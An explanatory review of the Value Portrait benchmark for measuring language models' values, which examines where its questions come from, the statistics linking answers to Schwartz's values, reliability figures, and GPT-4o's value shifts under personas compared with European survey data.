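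Polarizing answers are statistically useful because Han and colleagues link an item to a value by correlating people's ratings of the answer with their scores on that value. If everyone gives an answer the same rating, the ratings can't correlate with anything. The sensible, balanced advice chatbots usually try to give would therefore make poor items, and the answers most useful for measurement may differ from those users normally receive.

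ShareGPT and LMSYS contain the chatbots' actual replies, Reddit users had commented on the posts, and Abby had answered her letters. These answers would have been more realistic, but they vary greatly in length, and few questions would have had five clearly different answers of similar quality. Short answers also suit a survey that Han and colleagues expected people to finish in about 20 minutes.

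GPT-4o wrote every answer in the benchmark, and four of the 44 models tested are versions of GPT-4o, so these models may favour text in their own style. A general liking for that style should do little harm to the profile, because it would apply to every answer and centring removes a model's overall level of agreement. A subtler limitation is that the benchmark contains only positions that GPT-4o produced as plausible alternatives. Some answers that a devout grandmother or a ruthless executive would give may be missing, and later steps cannot add them.

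### How closely the questions match what users ask

Han and colleagues claim in their abstract that the items capture "real-life user-LLM interactions". Strictly speaking, this is true of 52 of the 104 questions and none of the answers. The Reddit posts and letters are real, but their writers were addressing a forum or a columnist, though people may well take similar problems to a chatbot.

The topics are also unusual for questions to a chatbot. Han and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini sort the 104 questions into 30 categories, and a question could belong to several.

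| Topic | Share of questions |
| --- | --- |
| Philosophy and ethics | 51.0% |
| Relationships and dating | 40.4% |
| Personal growth and development | 34.6% |
| Family and parenting | 32.7% |
| Education and learning | 19.2% |
| Social media and communication | 15.4% |
| Work and career | 13.5% |
| Health and wellness | 12.5% |
| Politics and current events | 4.8% |
| Technology | 4.8% |

The best available figures on everyday use look very different. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations on ChatGPT's consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025. A language model assigned each message to one of 24 categories. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing together accounted for about 77% of use. Requests for tutoring or teaching made up 10.2% of messages, computer programming 4.2%, and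 relationships and personal reflection 1.9%.

The two sets of figures can't be compared directly because each ChatGPT message received one label, while the *Value Portrait* questions averaged about three. If someone wants help wording an apology to their sister, Chatterji and colleagues' classifier may count it as writing, but o3-mini could have counted it under relationships as well. General how-to advice, another 8.5% of ChatGPT messages, must also include some personal decisions. So 1.9% is probably too low an estimate of how often values are at stake, but a more generous count would hardly bring it near 40%.

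Other estimates of personal use are higher. Zao-Sanders, also writing in 2025, ranked therapy and companionship first among all uses of generative AI. The ranking drew on examples collected by hand from Reddit, Quora and online articles, which Chatterji and colleagues think gave an unrepresentative picture. They are probably right, since people are more likely to post about a chatbot that comforted them than about one that corrected their grammar. However, most of Chatterji's team worked at OpenAI, and outsiders cannot repeat their analysis on the same private messages.

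Automatic labels for personal messages are a weak point in such studies. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a separate study with the same main title that covers users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, checked its own classifier of what users were trying to do. Only 35% of the messages that the classifier marked as expressing views or feelings belonged in that category. Although this category differs from relationships and personal reflection, the result shows that a small category can easily consist mostly of mislabeled messages.

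More recent work suggests that personal use is growing. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) followed individual users over time and found that they started with a narrow set of uses and gradually moved on to more sensitive topics, such as health and mental health. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) found that use also broadened towards conversational, reflective and personal topics in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations that users agreed to share. If this continues, the questions in *Value Portrait* will become more typical than they were when Han and colleagues chose them.

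Even personal questions do not always involve a conflict of values. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, examined 10,000 opening requests from WildChat for tensions between Schwartz's values. They found such tensions in 23 requests, which were a quarter of the requests for personal advice but only 0.23% of the sample. GPT-4o-mini had judged a far larger share of LMSYS questions, 10%, relevant to values. The two filters used different criteria, since a question can leave room for different values without setting two of them against each other. But by either standard, *Value Portrait* represents a small part of what people type into chatbots.

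The selection is still defensible. Han and colleagues argue that technical questions generally produce fewer value-laden answers, and a test made up of a typical day's messages would consist mostly of translation, recipes and spreadsheets. Even 1.9% of the roughly 2.6 billion messages ChatGPT received each day in June 2025 is about 50 million. But the selection limits what the test can show. A *Value Portrait* profile describes which short pieces of advice a model endorses on contested personal and ethical questions. It doesn't show what the model emphasizes when it summarizes a news article or edits a job application, although values can affect those too.

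### Rating an answer instead of giving one

The larger difference from real use is the model's task. A lonely user wants a reply, but in *Value Portrait* the model sees the user's message followed by somebody else's answer, and can only rate, on the PVQ's six-point scale, how similar that answer is to its own thoughts. Two of the three versions of the instructions present the exchange as a "scenario", which makes it fairly obvious that nobody is waiting for help.

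A model's own reply to the lonely user would usually be longer and could easily include all five of GPT-4o's suggestions. The ratings can't show which suggestion the model would put first or leave out, and those choices matter to the user. A model might also agree with an answer it would never give on its own.

Real conversations also continue after the first reply. In the Australian data, conversations about relationships and personal reflection lasted 2.96 turns on average, compared with 1.35 for translation. Later, a user may object, or mention that the old friends have all moved away, and a good adviser would respond to that. Using only first messages keeps the items self-contained, but it leaves out the later turns, where a model might change its answer to suit the user or keep it.

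Han and colleagues used ratings to link answers to values through people whose values they had measured. The people in their survey answered the same question about the same answers, on the same scale, as the models did. If each model wrote its own reply, someone would have to decide which values each new reply expressed, and the results would depend on annotators' perceptions, which Han and colleagues wanted to avoid.

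Poole and Jahanbakhsh take the opposite view of this trade-off. They let models write freely and use a language model to identify the values in the text. They cite earlier work in which such labels matched the consensus of human annotators better than individual annotators did. This evidence reasonably supports using the labels to describe how readers understand a text, but it doesn't fully answer Han and colleagues, who object that readers can agree on the value a text seems to express and still be wrong about which people would endorse it.

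### Where other tests get their prompts

Several other recent projects also needed prompts that involve values, and most of them gave up some realism in return for size or control.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh had a language model write 1,501 first-person scenarios. They sampled 132 pairs of values, each pair drawn from two different higher-order groups, and asked the model for situations in which the two values conflict and both sides are defensible. In one, the narrator has won a six-month residency to document street vendors, but elderly neighbours and a sister with newborn twins depend on them at home. Invented scenarios can cover Schwartz's circle of values evenly, which real questions will not do on their own. But they also tend to be tidier than real questions, because few users lay out both sides of a dilemma so fairly before asking what matters most.

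*VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) uses Wikipedia's sections on controversies to produce about 115,000 pairs of prompts. Each pair frames the two sides of a public debate, and a language model judges whether the tested model's two replies express the same underlying view. The test measures consistency and does not produce a profile of Schwartz's values. It also concerns public issues, which account for less than 5% of the questions in *Value Portrait*.

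*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) collects both ratings and replies from each model. For each scenario, the model indicates which of the ten values the advice to the user should encourage or discourage. It also writes the advice twice, once directly and once after a structured series of reasoning steps. Researchers can compare the model's stated preferences with its advice on the same case, which *Value Portrait* does not allow.

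The closest relative in its sampling comes from Han and Jo's own laboratory. Han, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, collected 26,334 opening questions related to Schwartz's values, all from ShareGPT and LMSYS. That is close to the 27,000 or so questions from these two logs that passed the relevance filter for *Value Portrait*, so it is probably much the same pool. Here the models answered freely, and GPT-4o-mini marked whether each reply expressed a given value. Han, Lim and colleagues used the replies to locate patterns inside the models that correspond to each value, not to publish profiles. (Anthropic has also studied values in live conversations with its model Claude, but without starting from Schwartz's ten.)

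| Work | Source of prompts | Number | The model's task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Value Portrait* | Chat logs, Reddit, advice column | 104 questions, 520 items | Rate a given answer |
| *Dual Mechanisms* | Chat logs | 26,334 questions | Write a reply |
| Poole and Jahanbakhsh | Language model | 1,501 scenarios | Write a reply |
| *VAL-Bench* | Wikipedia controversies | About 115,000 pairs | Write a reply to each side |

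*Value Portrait* is by far the smallest of these, mainly because people had to rate every item. *Dual Mechanisms* shows that the same logs can supply about 500 times as many chatbot questions, with free-form replies, if a language model does the labelling. Researchers could combine the two approaches by having models write their own replies to the 104 questions and asking people with known PVQ scores to rate those replies. But every new model would then need a new survey, whereas the existing 520 items can be given to any number of models at almost no cost.

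## How is an item tied to a value, and does the tie hold?

We can infer a model's values from its agreement with a piece of advice only if we know which value the advice goes with. Some researchers ask a reader, either a person or another model, which value a text expresses. For *Value Portrait*, Han and colleagues instead asked people how much they agreed with each text, measured those people's values, and correlated the two.

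### What readers see in a text

In *ValueNet*, Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2021) labelled 21,374 short descriptions of everyday behaviour, which they found by searching a larger collection for keywords related to each of Schwartz's ten values. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, read the definition of one value and judged whether a behaviour supported it, went against it or was unrelated to it. Four workers judged each description and agreed 64.9% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.48. Qiu and colleagues kept only the descriptions on which at least three of the four workers agreed.

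In *Value FULCRA*, Yao, Yi and colleagues (2023) left most of the labelling to GPT-4. Their 5,000 texts are answers that language models gave to provocative questions, such as how much a hitman costs. For each answer, GPT-4 marked 58 detailed value items as supported (+1), opposed (−1) or absent (0), and these marks also yield labels for the ten basic values. GPT-4 labelled each answer with five different prompts, and the researchers kept the majority label. Three people with master's degrees in psychology corrected the labels for the answers on which the five results differed most. In a trial on 200 answers, GPT-4's labels from different prompts agreed at about 0.72 for the ten values, at least as consistently as the human annotators agreed with one another.

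Both methods are practical for labeling thousands of texts, and most readers would find the labels reasonable. But Han and colleagues distrust such labels because readers who agree on them could all share the same stereotype.

A text that expresses a value doesn't necessarily appeal most to people who prioritize that value. For example, a reply warning that hiring a hitman is illegal clearly expresses concern for safety, but nearly everyone would endorse it, so agreement hardly distinguishes people who put Security first from people who put it last. An answer may also appeal mostly to ambitious people without mentioning ambition.

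### What the people who agree with it value

Han and colleagues recruited 681 people through Prolific, a website for online studies, with equal numbers across age groups and genders. (Qiu and colleagues' 681 workers were a different sample.) An average of 46 people rated each of the 520 items, so each person rated about 35. Participants rated the answers using the same question and scale as the models. They filled in the 21-item PVQ and a ten-item personality questionnaire at the end, so that the questionnaires would not influence the ratings. Han and colleagues excluded people who failed more than two attention checks, finished in under six minutes or gave the same response throughout a questionnaire. They also removed about 5% for answering related questions inconsistently.

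Han and colleagues then calculated a Spearman correlation, which compares rank orders, between the ratings of each item and the raters' scores on each value. They call this a value correlation, and they counted it as a link if it was above 0.3 or below −0.3, with a p-value below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of getting a correlation at least that far from zero if the two were unrelated in the wider population. They found 549 links with the ten values and 287 with five personality traits.

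This method doesn't require anyone to decide what an answer expresses, and it can find associations that no annotator would have guessed. However, the 21-item PVQ has an average reliability of only 0.57, and this measurement error lowers the correlations. Under the usual correction, an observed correlation of 0.30 corresponds to a true correlation of about 0.40 (0.30 divided by the square root of 0.57), or more if people's ratings of the answers also contain error. A cut-off of 0.3 is therefore high for a single short piece of advice.

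### Advice for a lonely user

Han and colleagues print eight items with their correlations, which give an idea of what the survey found. The table shows only correlations beyond 0.3.

| Advice or answer | Positive links | Negative links |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Let a stepson face the natural consequences of quitting | Benevolence 0.316, Universalism 0.303 | Achievement −0.322 |
| A wife should accept her husband's vegetarian cooking or cook more herself | Power 0.354, Benevolence 0.319 | None |
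| Find other company while a husband is out at sport | Hedonism 0.342 | Benevolence −0.315 |
| Ask a trusted adult to help a friend who takes drugs | Conformity 0.526 | Self-Direction −0.361 |
| Try urban exploration or geocaching instead of spending | Hedonism 0.345 | Security −0.335 |
| Love is both feeling and action and needs constant care | Power 0.326, Stimulation 0.309 | Universalism −0.379, Benevolence −0.310 |
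| If lonely, contact family, old friends or colleagues | Achievement 0.488, Power 0.374 | Tradition −0.401, Benevolence −0.337 |
| Some people value tall women for their presence and elegance | Power 0.479, Achievement 0.384, Hedonism 0.377 | Universalism −0.476, Self-Direction −0.375, Benevolence −0.347 |

Most of these results make sense, such as people who value Conformity bringing in an adult and those who value Security being less keen on exploring abandoned buildings. The advice on vegetarian cooking is harder to interpret because it is linked positively to both Power and Benevolence, which are almost opposite each other on Schwartz's circle.

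The advice to the lonely user is the most puzzling case. Most annotators would probably have labelled it Benevolence because it is about family and friends. But in the survey, the people who cared most about Benevolence tended to agree with it less, and those who cared about Achievement agreed more.

Han and colleagues treat this item as a success. They find its advice about old friends more natural than an answer that GPT-4o wrote to express Power, which told the lonely user to seek out influential circles and gain social standing. They consider that answer forced. They also point to the item's positive correlations with Achievement and Power, but they don't discuss its negative correlation with Benevolence.

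A plausible explanation is weak evidence that the result is an insight. Ambitious people may like the advice because old contacts take less time than new ones, but the opposite correlations would have been even easier to explain.

The correlations are also imprecise. With 46 raters, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.23 to 0.68 for the Achievement correlation and from −0.57 to −0.05 for the Benevolence one. (*Value Portrait* does not report these intervals or the other recalculations below, which follow from its sample sizes.) A correlation of 0.488 has a p-value of roughly 0.0006, which is impressive for one test. But Han and colleagues calculated 5,200 correlations, and about three that strong would be expected by chance.

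Another possible explanation is that some participants rate nearly everything "like me", both the portraits and the answers. After centring, their value scores are all close to zero. Most people score well above zero on Benevolence and well below it on Power, so these participants appear unusually low on Benevolence and unusually high on Power. A few of them among the 46 could make any bland, agreeable answer correlate positively with Power and Achievement and negatively with Benevolence. The two blandest answers in the table, on love and on loneliness, both show roughly this pattern.

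The personality results for the loneliness item also fit. Agreement with it correlated −0.425 with agreeableness, −0.395 with conscientiousness and +0.339 with neuroticism. Someone who answers every item alike would score near the middle of these scales, while most people describe themselves as fairly agreeable and conscientious and not very neurotic.

This explanation is untested and doesn't account for the negative correlation with Tradition. It also assumes that Han and colleagues centred the participants' PVQ scores. They don't say so, but they probably did, because without centring, value scores mostly rise and fall together, and an item would seldom have strong correlations in both directions. They could test the explanation with their existing data by subtracting each participant's average rating from their ratings of the answers. Until someone does, noise or response style seems at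 least as likely as insight to explain this item's correlations.

### How many links would chance produce?

Pairing 520 items with ten values gives 5,200 correlations. With 46 raters, a correlation beyond ±0.3 occurs by chance about 4.3% of the time, so about 220 correlations would still pass that threshold if people's values had nothing to do with their ratings. The ten value scores are related to one another, which makes the number of false links less predictable but doesn't change the average number.

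Han and colleagues found 549 links, two and a half times as many as expected by chance. About 70% of the answers had at least one link, where chance would give about 35%. The items therefore clearly contain information about values, but up to 40% of the links could be accidental. The actual share is a little lower, perhaps 35%, because a false link can only arise where there is no real one. The results for personality traits are almost the same, with 287 links found and about 110 expected by chance.

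The standard ways to deal with this problem are to correct for the number of tests or to repeat the survey with new people and keep the links that reappear. Han and colleagues report neither. The Bonferroni correction, the strictest common one, would divide the 0.05 threshold by 5,200, and an item would then need a correlation of about 0.60. None of the printed examples reaches that. Repeating the survey with new people would be much more useful, because the correction would probably remove nearly all the real links along with the false ones.

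A second survey would also properly test validity. Han and colleagues say that keeping only items with a correlation of at least 0.3 ensures that the items represent their values. But they selected the items for their high correlations in this sample, so the same correlations cannot confirm that the selection worked. Some items would fall below the cut-off in a second group of people, and only a second survey can show how many.

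The sample is also too small for the intended power. Han and colleagues say they chose about 46 people per item to detect correlations of 0.3 with a power of 0.8, where power is the probability that a study detects a real effect of a given size. The standard calculation for a two-sided test gives a power of about 0.5. The cut-off is 0.3, so if the true correlation is also 0.3, the correlation in a sample will exceed the cut-off only about half of the time. With 46 people, the power reaches 0.8 only for correlations of about 0.40 or more.

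As a result, the survey missed about half of the true correlations of 0.3. Those it detected look stronger than they are, because only overestimates passed. An item with a true correlation of 0.30 that passes will have a measured correlation of about 0.41 on average. To reach the intended power, Han and colleagues would have needed about 85 people per item, or about 1,260 participants giving 35 ratings each.

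For each value, Han and colleagues score only the items with a positive correlation of at least 0.3, so negative links are ignored. If a model agrees with the advice to the lonely user, its scores on Achievement and Power go up, but its scores on Benevolence and Tradition, to which the advice is negatively linked, don't change apart from the centring. Most questionnaires would reverse the rating of a negatively linked item and count it. Ignoring these links wastes information and leaves the benchmark without items on which agreement lowers a value score. Such items help guard against respondents who agree with everything.

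In the eight printed examples, 14 of the 25 links are positive. If that is typical, about 300 links count towards the scores, and about 110 of them are due to chance. An item linked to Tradition by accident contributes ratings that have nothing to do with Tradition. Over many such items, these ratings will average close to the model's general level of agreement, which centring sets to zero. Accidental links should therefore mostly shrink a profile's highs and lows, perhaps by a third, and only occasionally change the order of values with similar scores.

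Chance links may also make the benchmark look more balanced than it is. Han and colleagues report that the value with the most items has 3.69 times as many as the value with the fewest, compared with 9.76 times in ValueNet and 18.4 times in FULCRA. Some of this improvement must come from chance links, because they are spread evenly over the ten values, at about 22 each.

### Were the older labels wrong?

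Han and colleagues tested the older labels to justify their survey. They drew 20 texts each from ValueNet and FULCRA, and had 40 people respond to each text and fill in the PVQ. For ValueNet, people indicated whether they would do or say the thing described. For FULCRA, they rated how likely they would be to answer as the speaker did. The responses confirmed the original label for only one ValueNet text and two FULCRA texts. The sentence "I bought her gifts from Amazon Prime" is labelled Universalism, but people's responses to it correlated negatively with their Universalism scores.

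They had also tried to produce answers for particular values by telling GPT-4o that it was a person deeply guided by a certain value and asking for a short answer that reflected it. Of the 80 answers, 47 were linked to some value, but only nine to the intended one. The table compares these results with those expected by chance.

| Texts tested | Linked to any value | Expected by chance | Linked to the labelled or intended value |
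| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 from ValueNet | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| 20 from FULCRA | 11 | 8 | 2 |
| 80 answers written for a value | 47 | About 30 | 9 |
| 520 final answers | About 70% | About 35% | No label intended |

(The third row assumes roughly 40 to 46 raters per answer, since Han and colleagues don't give the number.)

Most of the links in the ValueNet and FULCRA samples could be accidental. With ten values and 40 people, a text has about a 40% chance of showing at least one link even if no real link exists. Han and colleagues conclude that the labels that didn't match the links "likely reflect annotators' biases and stereotypes", but if a text labelled Benevolence is linked to Stimulation by chance, the mismatch isn't evidence of a stereotype.

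The test still counts somewhat against the labels. If every label had reflected a true correlation of 0.3, the survey would have confirmed about nine of the 20 in each set, despite its low power. It confirmed only one in one set and two in the other. If the labels had been worthless, it would have confirmed about one of the 40 texts, which is not far from the actual total of three. Weak real correlations of around 0.1 would also fit this result. The labels are therefore poor predictors of who agrees with a text, but the survey covered too few texts to show how poor. The labels may still correctly describe what the texts express, since few people would disagree with many of FULCRA's safer replies, whatever their values.

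Of the 80 answers written to express a given value, nine matched it, compared with about two expected by chance. About 40 should have matched if every answer had a true correlation of 0.3 with its intended value. Nine matches would be expected if the average true correlation was a little over 0.1. Han and colleagues infer that models can recognise values in a text but struggle to write what people who hold them would say. That may be right, but the answers could also have failed because they exaggerated the values. Hardly anyone, even among people who value power, would tell a lonely person to raise their social standing, and an answer that everyone rejects produces no correlations.

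There is better evidence on whether models can infer people's values from their writing. In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), 20 people chatted with an AI companion about their daily lives for about a month, sending an average of 159 messages each. They also filled in the 57-item PVQ. A language model then read each person's chats and answered the same questionnaire on that person's behalf.

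The model's value scores correlated about 0.58 with the participants' own. On average, 30.1% of its ratings matched theirs exactly and 63.6% came within one point. If the model and the participants had both chosen ratings uniformly at random, these figures would be about 17% and 44%. Most people rank the ten values in a broadly similar order, so the model could have done fairly well by guessing that order without reading the chats. When participants compared the two profiles without knowing which was which, 15 of the 20 preferred the one from their own questionnaire.

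The model overestimated Self-Direction and underestimated Tradition, and it tended to give low ratings to values that participants hadn't mentioned. One participant had rated the stability of his country at five out of six, but the model gave him a two because he had never brought the subject up. Another had given the protection of nature the highest rating and also received a two. A model that labelled texts with such a tendency would distort every profile in the same direction, and averaging over more texts would not correct this. Yun and colleagues studied a small group with an average age of 23, so the particular errors may not generalise. But their results suggest that a model can infer something about a person's values from a month of conversation, whereas FULCRA's labels depend on a single reply.

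### Links that follow the circle

Many items in *Value Portrait* are linked to several values. Han and colleagues argue that this is natural, since the portraits in the PVQ itself correlate with an average of 2.62 values each in their data. They found that the multiple links follow the circular order of values in Schwartz's theory, and they take this as evidence that the items are valid.

To show this, they took every pair of values linked to the same item and counted the steps between them on the circle, from one for neighbours to five for opposites. The two values were 1.59 steps apart on average when both links had the same sign, and 3.54 when the signs differed. Pairs drawn at random would average 2.8. The item about tall women fits well, with positive links to Power and Achievement, which are neighbours, and a negative link to Universalism, on the other side of the circle.

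However, the same pattern would appear if people had rated the answers at random. Suppose the people who rated an answer highly also happen to score high on Benevolence. They will probably score high on Universalism and low on Power as well, because people's scores on these values are correlated. This makes the answer more likely to have a positive link to Universalism and a negative link to Power. So the links follow the circle because the participants' PVQ scores follow it.

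A rough calculation shows the strength of this effect. Suppose that, across participants, neighbouring values correlate at 0.25, and values two, three, four and five steps apart correlate at 0, −0.20, −0.35 and −0.40. These figures are invented, but centred scores have roughly this pattern, and each value's correlations with all ten values, including itself, sum to zero, as they must. Random ratings by 46 people would then produce average distances of about 1.4 for links with the same sign and 3.8 for links with opposite signs. This result fits the circle of values even more closely than the one Han and colleagues found, so the distances cannot distinguish real links from accidental ones.

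The number of pairs is better evidence. On the same assumptions, random ratings would yield about 20 pairs with the same sign and 55 with opposite signs, while Han and colleagues found 154 and 290. As with the total number of links, these are too many for chance alone, but the counts don't show which pairs are real.

Linking one item to several values also affects how the models' scores relate to one another. A model's rating of the item about tall women counts towards Power, Achievement and Hedonism, so these three scores will tend to rise and fall together regardless of the model's values. Researchers who find Schwartz's circle of values in the models' *Value Portrait* scores should therefore first check how much of it comes from shared items.

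### What the high reliability figures mean

Han and colleagues also report how consistently the models respond to the items for each value. They use the coefficient alpha (in full, Cronbach's alpha):

α = N / (N − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

N is the number of items. The variances measure how much the models differ on each item and on the total of all items. If models that rate one item highly also rate the others highly, their totals differ a lot, so the fraction becomes small and alpha approaches 1. If the items are uncorrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is 0.

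The results look excellent. Alpha was 0.76 for Tradition, between 0.87 and 0.89 for Security, Self-Direction, Conformity, Universalism and Benevolence, and between 0.92 and 0.96 for Hedonism, Stimulation, Achievement and Power. The four human instruments that Schwartz reviewed had average alphas between 0.57 and 0.77.

This is partly because alpha rises with the number of items, and *Value Portrait* has far more items per value than the PVQ. With 30 items, an average correlation of 0.2 between items gives an alpha of 0.88.

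More seriously, alpha also rises when some models agree more readily than others, whatever the item. In the invented example below, four models rate two items that belong to the same value.

| Model | Average over the whole test | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 1, centred | Item 2, centred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 3 | 1 | +1 | −1 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 5 | +1 | +1 |
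| D | 5 | 4 | 6 | −1 | +1 |

The raw ratings have variances of 1.67 and 5.67, and the variance of the totals is 12, so alpha is 2 × (1 − 7.33/12), or 0.78, which is above the usual threshold of 0.70. But the two items appear consistent only because models C and D rate everything higher than A and B do. After centring, each item's variance is 1.33, the variance of the totals is 2.67, and alpha is exactly 0. With 20 items of this kind instead of two, the raw alpha would be about 0.97, slightly higher than the best result in *Value Portrait*.

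The models in the benchmark differ in how much they agree with items in general. Han and colleagues also report the models' scores on the five personality traits, apparently without centring. An early version of Mistral Small averaged between 1.86 and 2.40 on all five traits, while DeepSeek-V3 averaged between 3.75 and 4.26. The items for these traits come from the same pool of 520 answers, so differences of up to two points in general agreement probably affect the raw ratings for the values too.

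Han and colleagues centre the final value scores, but they don't say whether they centred the ratings before calculating alpha. If they didn't, the coefficients may mostly reflect each model's general tendency to agree, which centring removes, and the reliability of the final scores would be unknown. Anyone with the models' ratings could find out by recalculating alpha on centred ratings.

Even a high alpha on centred ratings would show only that the models treat the items for a value alike. The items for Power might share a blunt tone, for instance, and the models might be responding to the tone rather than the value. People's ratings could help rule this out, but each participant rated only about 35 of the 520 answers, too few to estimate reliability across all the items for a value.

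## What happens to the profile when a model is given a persona or told to hold a value?

A default value profile comes from a model that hasn't been told who to be. Han and colleagues also tested GPT-4o after telling it, in one line, that it was a man, a Muslim or someone over 80, and again after telling it to hold one of Schwartz's ten values. They used the first experiment to look for biased ideas about groups of people, and the second to test how far a prompt can steer a model's values. The results also help to interpret the default profile, since some of it disappears when the model is given a role.

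### Men and women, left and right, young and old

The 25 persona prompts were very short (for example, "Your gender is male") and covered gender, age, politics, education, race, religion and income. For the first four categories, Han and colleagues compared GPT-4o's scores with the average values of 37,498 respondents to round 11 of the European Social Survey. That round took place in 2023 and 2024 in 29 European countries and Israel, and *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) also draws on it.

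GPT-4o did worst on gender. With a male persona, it scored 0.58 higher on Tradition and 0.51 higher on Conformity than with a female persona. In the survey, men scored 0.11 lower than women on Tradition and differed from them by only 0.02 on Conformity.

Han and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o greatly exaggerates political differences. The left-wing persona scored 0.74 higher than the right-wing one on Hedonism and 0.39 higher on Stimulation, compared with 0.03 and 0.07 in people. But these are two of the three values on which left and right differ least in the survey. On Universalism, where they differ most, the gaps were close, at 0.44 in GPT-4o and 0.37 in people.

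The age trends in the survey are strong. Conformity rises steadily from 0.26 below the overall average among people aged 20 to 39 to 0.51 above it among those over 80, while Stimulation falls from 0.33 above the average to 0.50 below it. The four age personas, from youngest to oldest, changed GPT-4o's Conformity score by +0.13, +0.17, +0.30 and +0.15, and its Stimulation score by +0.03, +0.06, +0.02 and −0.08.

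The table summarises all ten values for one pair of groups in each category. (These summary figures follow from the scores that Han and colleagues publish. The correlation is between the ten gaps in people and the ten gaps in GPT-4o.)

| Groups compared | Average gap, people | Average gap, GPT-4o | Values with the same direction | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men and women | 0.12 | 0.20 | 4 of 10 | −0.34 |
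| Left and right | 0.19 | 0.35 | 8 of 10 | 0.51 |
| Over 80 and 20 to 39 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 9 of 10 | 0.61 |
| Master's degree and less than high school | 0.20 | 0.18 | 3 of 10 | −0.30 |

So GPT-4o doesn't exaggerate every group difference. It roughly doubles the political differences and shrinks the age differences to less than half, although it gets the direction of nearly all of them right. For gender and education, its accuracy seems to be at or below chance. With only ten values, none of the four correlations is statistically significant by the usual standard, so the table gives only a rough picture.

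For religion, Han and colleagues publish only GPT-4o's scores. The atheist persona lowered Tradition by 0.51, and the Hindu, Jewish, Muslim and Protestant personas raised it by 0.13 to 0.47. Schwartz's theory would predict this, but it is an easy case because the definition of Tradition mentions religion.

### What nearly every persona changes

All 25 personas lowered GPT-4o's Benevolence score compared with its score without a persona, by 0.45 on average. The male persona lowered it by 0.37 and the female persona by 0.36. Universalism fell under every persona except the Protestant one, with an average drop of 0.34 across all 25. Security rose under every persona, by 0.33 on average, and Conformity rose under every persona except the female one, by 0.28 on average.

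These shifts are large compared with the default profile. The three dated versions of GPT-4o in *Value Portrait* have default Benevolence scores between 0.53 and 0.79, so the average persona lowers the score by more than half. Han and colleagues don't discuss this. The most likely explanation is that much of the default profile comes from the helpful assistant character that developers train the model to play, and GPT-4o partly drops that character when told it is a person of any kind.

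With the personas, higher Security and Conformity scores may bring GPT-4o closer to the human order of values, since general populations rank these two fourth and fifth. But the personas probably move it away from that order on Benevolence, which people in most countries put first, so the profile isn't necessarily more human overall.

The shift may also have more mundane explanations. The scores are centred, so if a persona makes the model more cautious and raises Security, other values have to fall. Any extra line at the top of the prompt might also change the ratings a little. Han and colleagues didn't include a neutral profile, such as a favourite colour, which would have shown how much of the shift comes from the format alone.

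### Is the comparison with people fair?

Each human group's score is relative to the average of all respondents, while each GPT-4o persona's score is relative to the model without a persona, which isn't an average person. If a single persona is compared with a single group, the general drop in Benevolence will look like a mistaken belief GPT-4o holds about that group. Comparing two personas with each other, as in the table above, avoids this because the baseline cancels out.

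The difference in instruments is harder to fix. The survey respondents rated PVQ portraits, while GPT-4o rated pieces of advice, some of which count towards a value only because of chance correlations. A gap of 0.2 on one instrument may not equal a gap of 0.2 on the other. Han and colleagues had better data for gender and age in their own survey, whose participants rated the same advice as GPT-4o, so the men's average ratings could be scored exactly like the male persona's.

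Han and colleagues report no margins of error, so some of the differences between personas may also be noise. Each value has about 29 items on average. If the rating of a single item typically changed by a point in either direction from one persona to another, a value's score would vary by nearly 0.2 by chance. The gender gap in Tradition is probably too large to be noise, but many of the smaller gaps could be.

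The one-line personas also don't specify a country, which may be the detail that matters most. In *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026), answers to questions about values differed far more between countries than between men and women. The average divergence, which is 0 when two groups answer identically, was 0.478 between countries, 0.214 between genders, and between 0.27 and 0.29 for age, education and income. Without a specified country, GPT-4o may well imagine an American, whereas the survey's respondents include Poles and Portuguese. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the survey provides little information about people outside Europe.

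A later study from the same laboratory removes two of these weaknesses. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave eight one-line personas to seven open-weight models and compared the resulting shifts with the European Social Survey. They derived one profile from the 40-item PVQ, a second from the 21-item version used in the survey, and a third from the probability each model assigned to the *Value Portrait* answers as its own replies.

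The table shows how closely the direction of each shift matched the human difference. The measure, cosine similarity, is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones.

| Persona | PVQ, 40 items | PVQ, 21 items | Probability of *Value Portrait* answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Male | 0.68 | 0.42 | −0.59 |
| Female | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| 20 to 39 | 0.95 | 0.60 | −0.26 |
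| Over 80 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Right-wing | 0.70 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| Left-wing | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Below university | 0.53 | 0.71 | −0.40 |
| University or above | 0.10 | −0.42 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.47 | −0.03 |

On the questionnaires, the models reproduce the pattern of differences between age and political groups fairly well but exaggerate their size. Relative to the spread of each profile, the models' shifts were 3 to 3.5 times as large as the human ones. When given a right-wing persona, Qwen3-235B lowered its Universalism score on the 40-item PVQ by 3.44 points on a six-point scale, whereas right-wing Europeans score about 0.2 below average.

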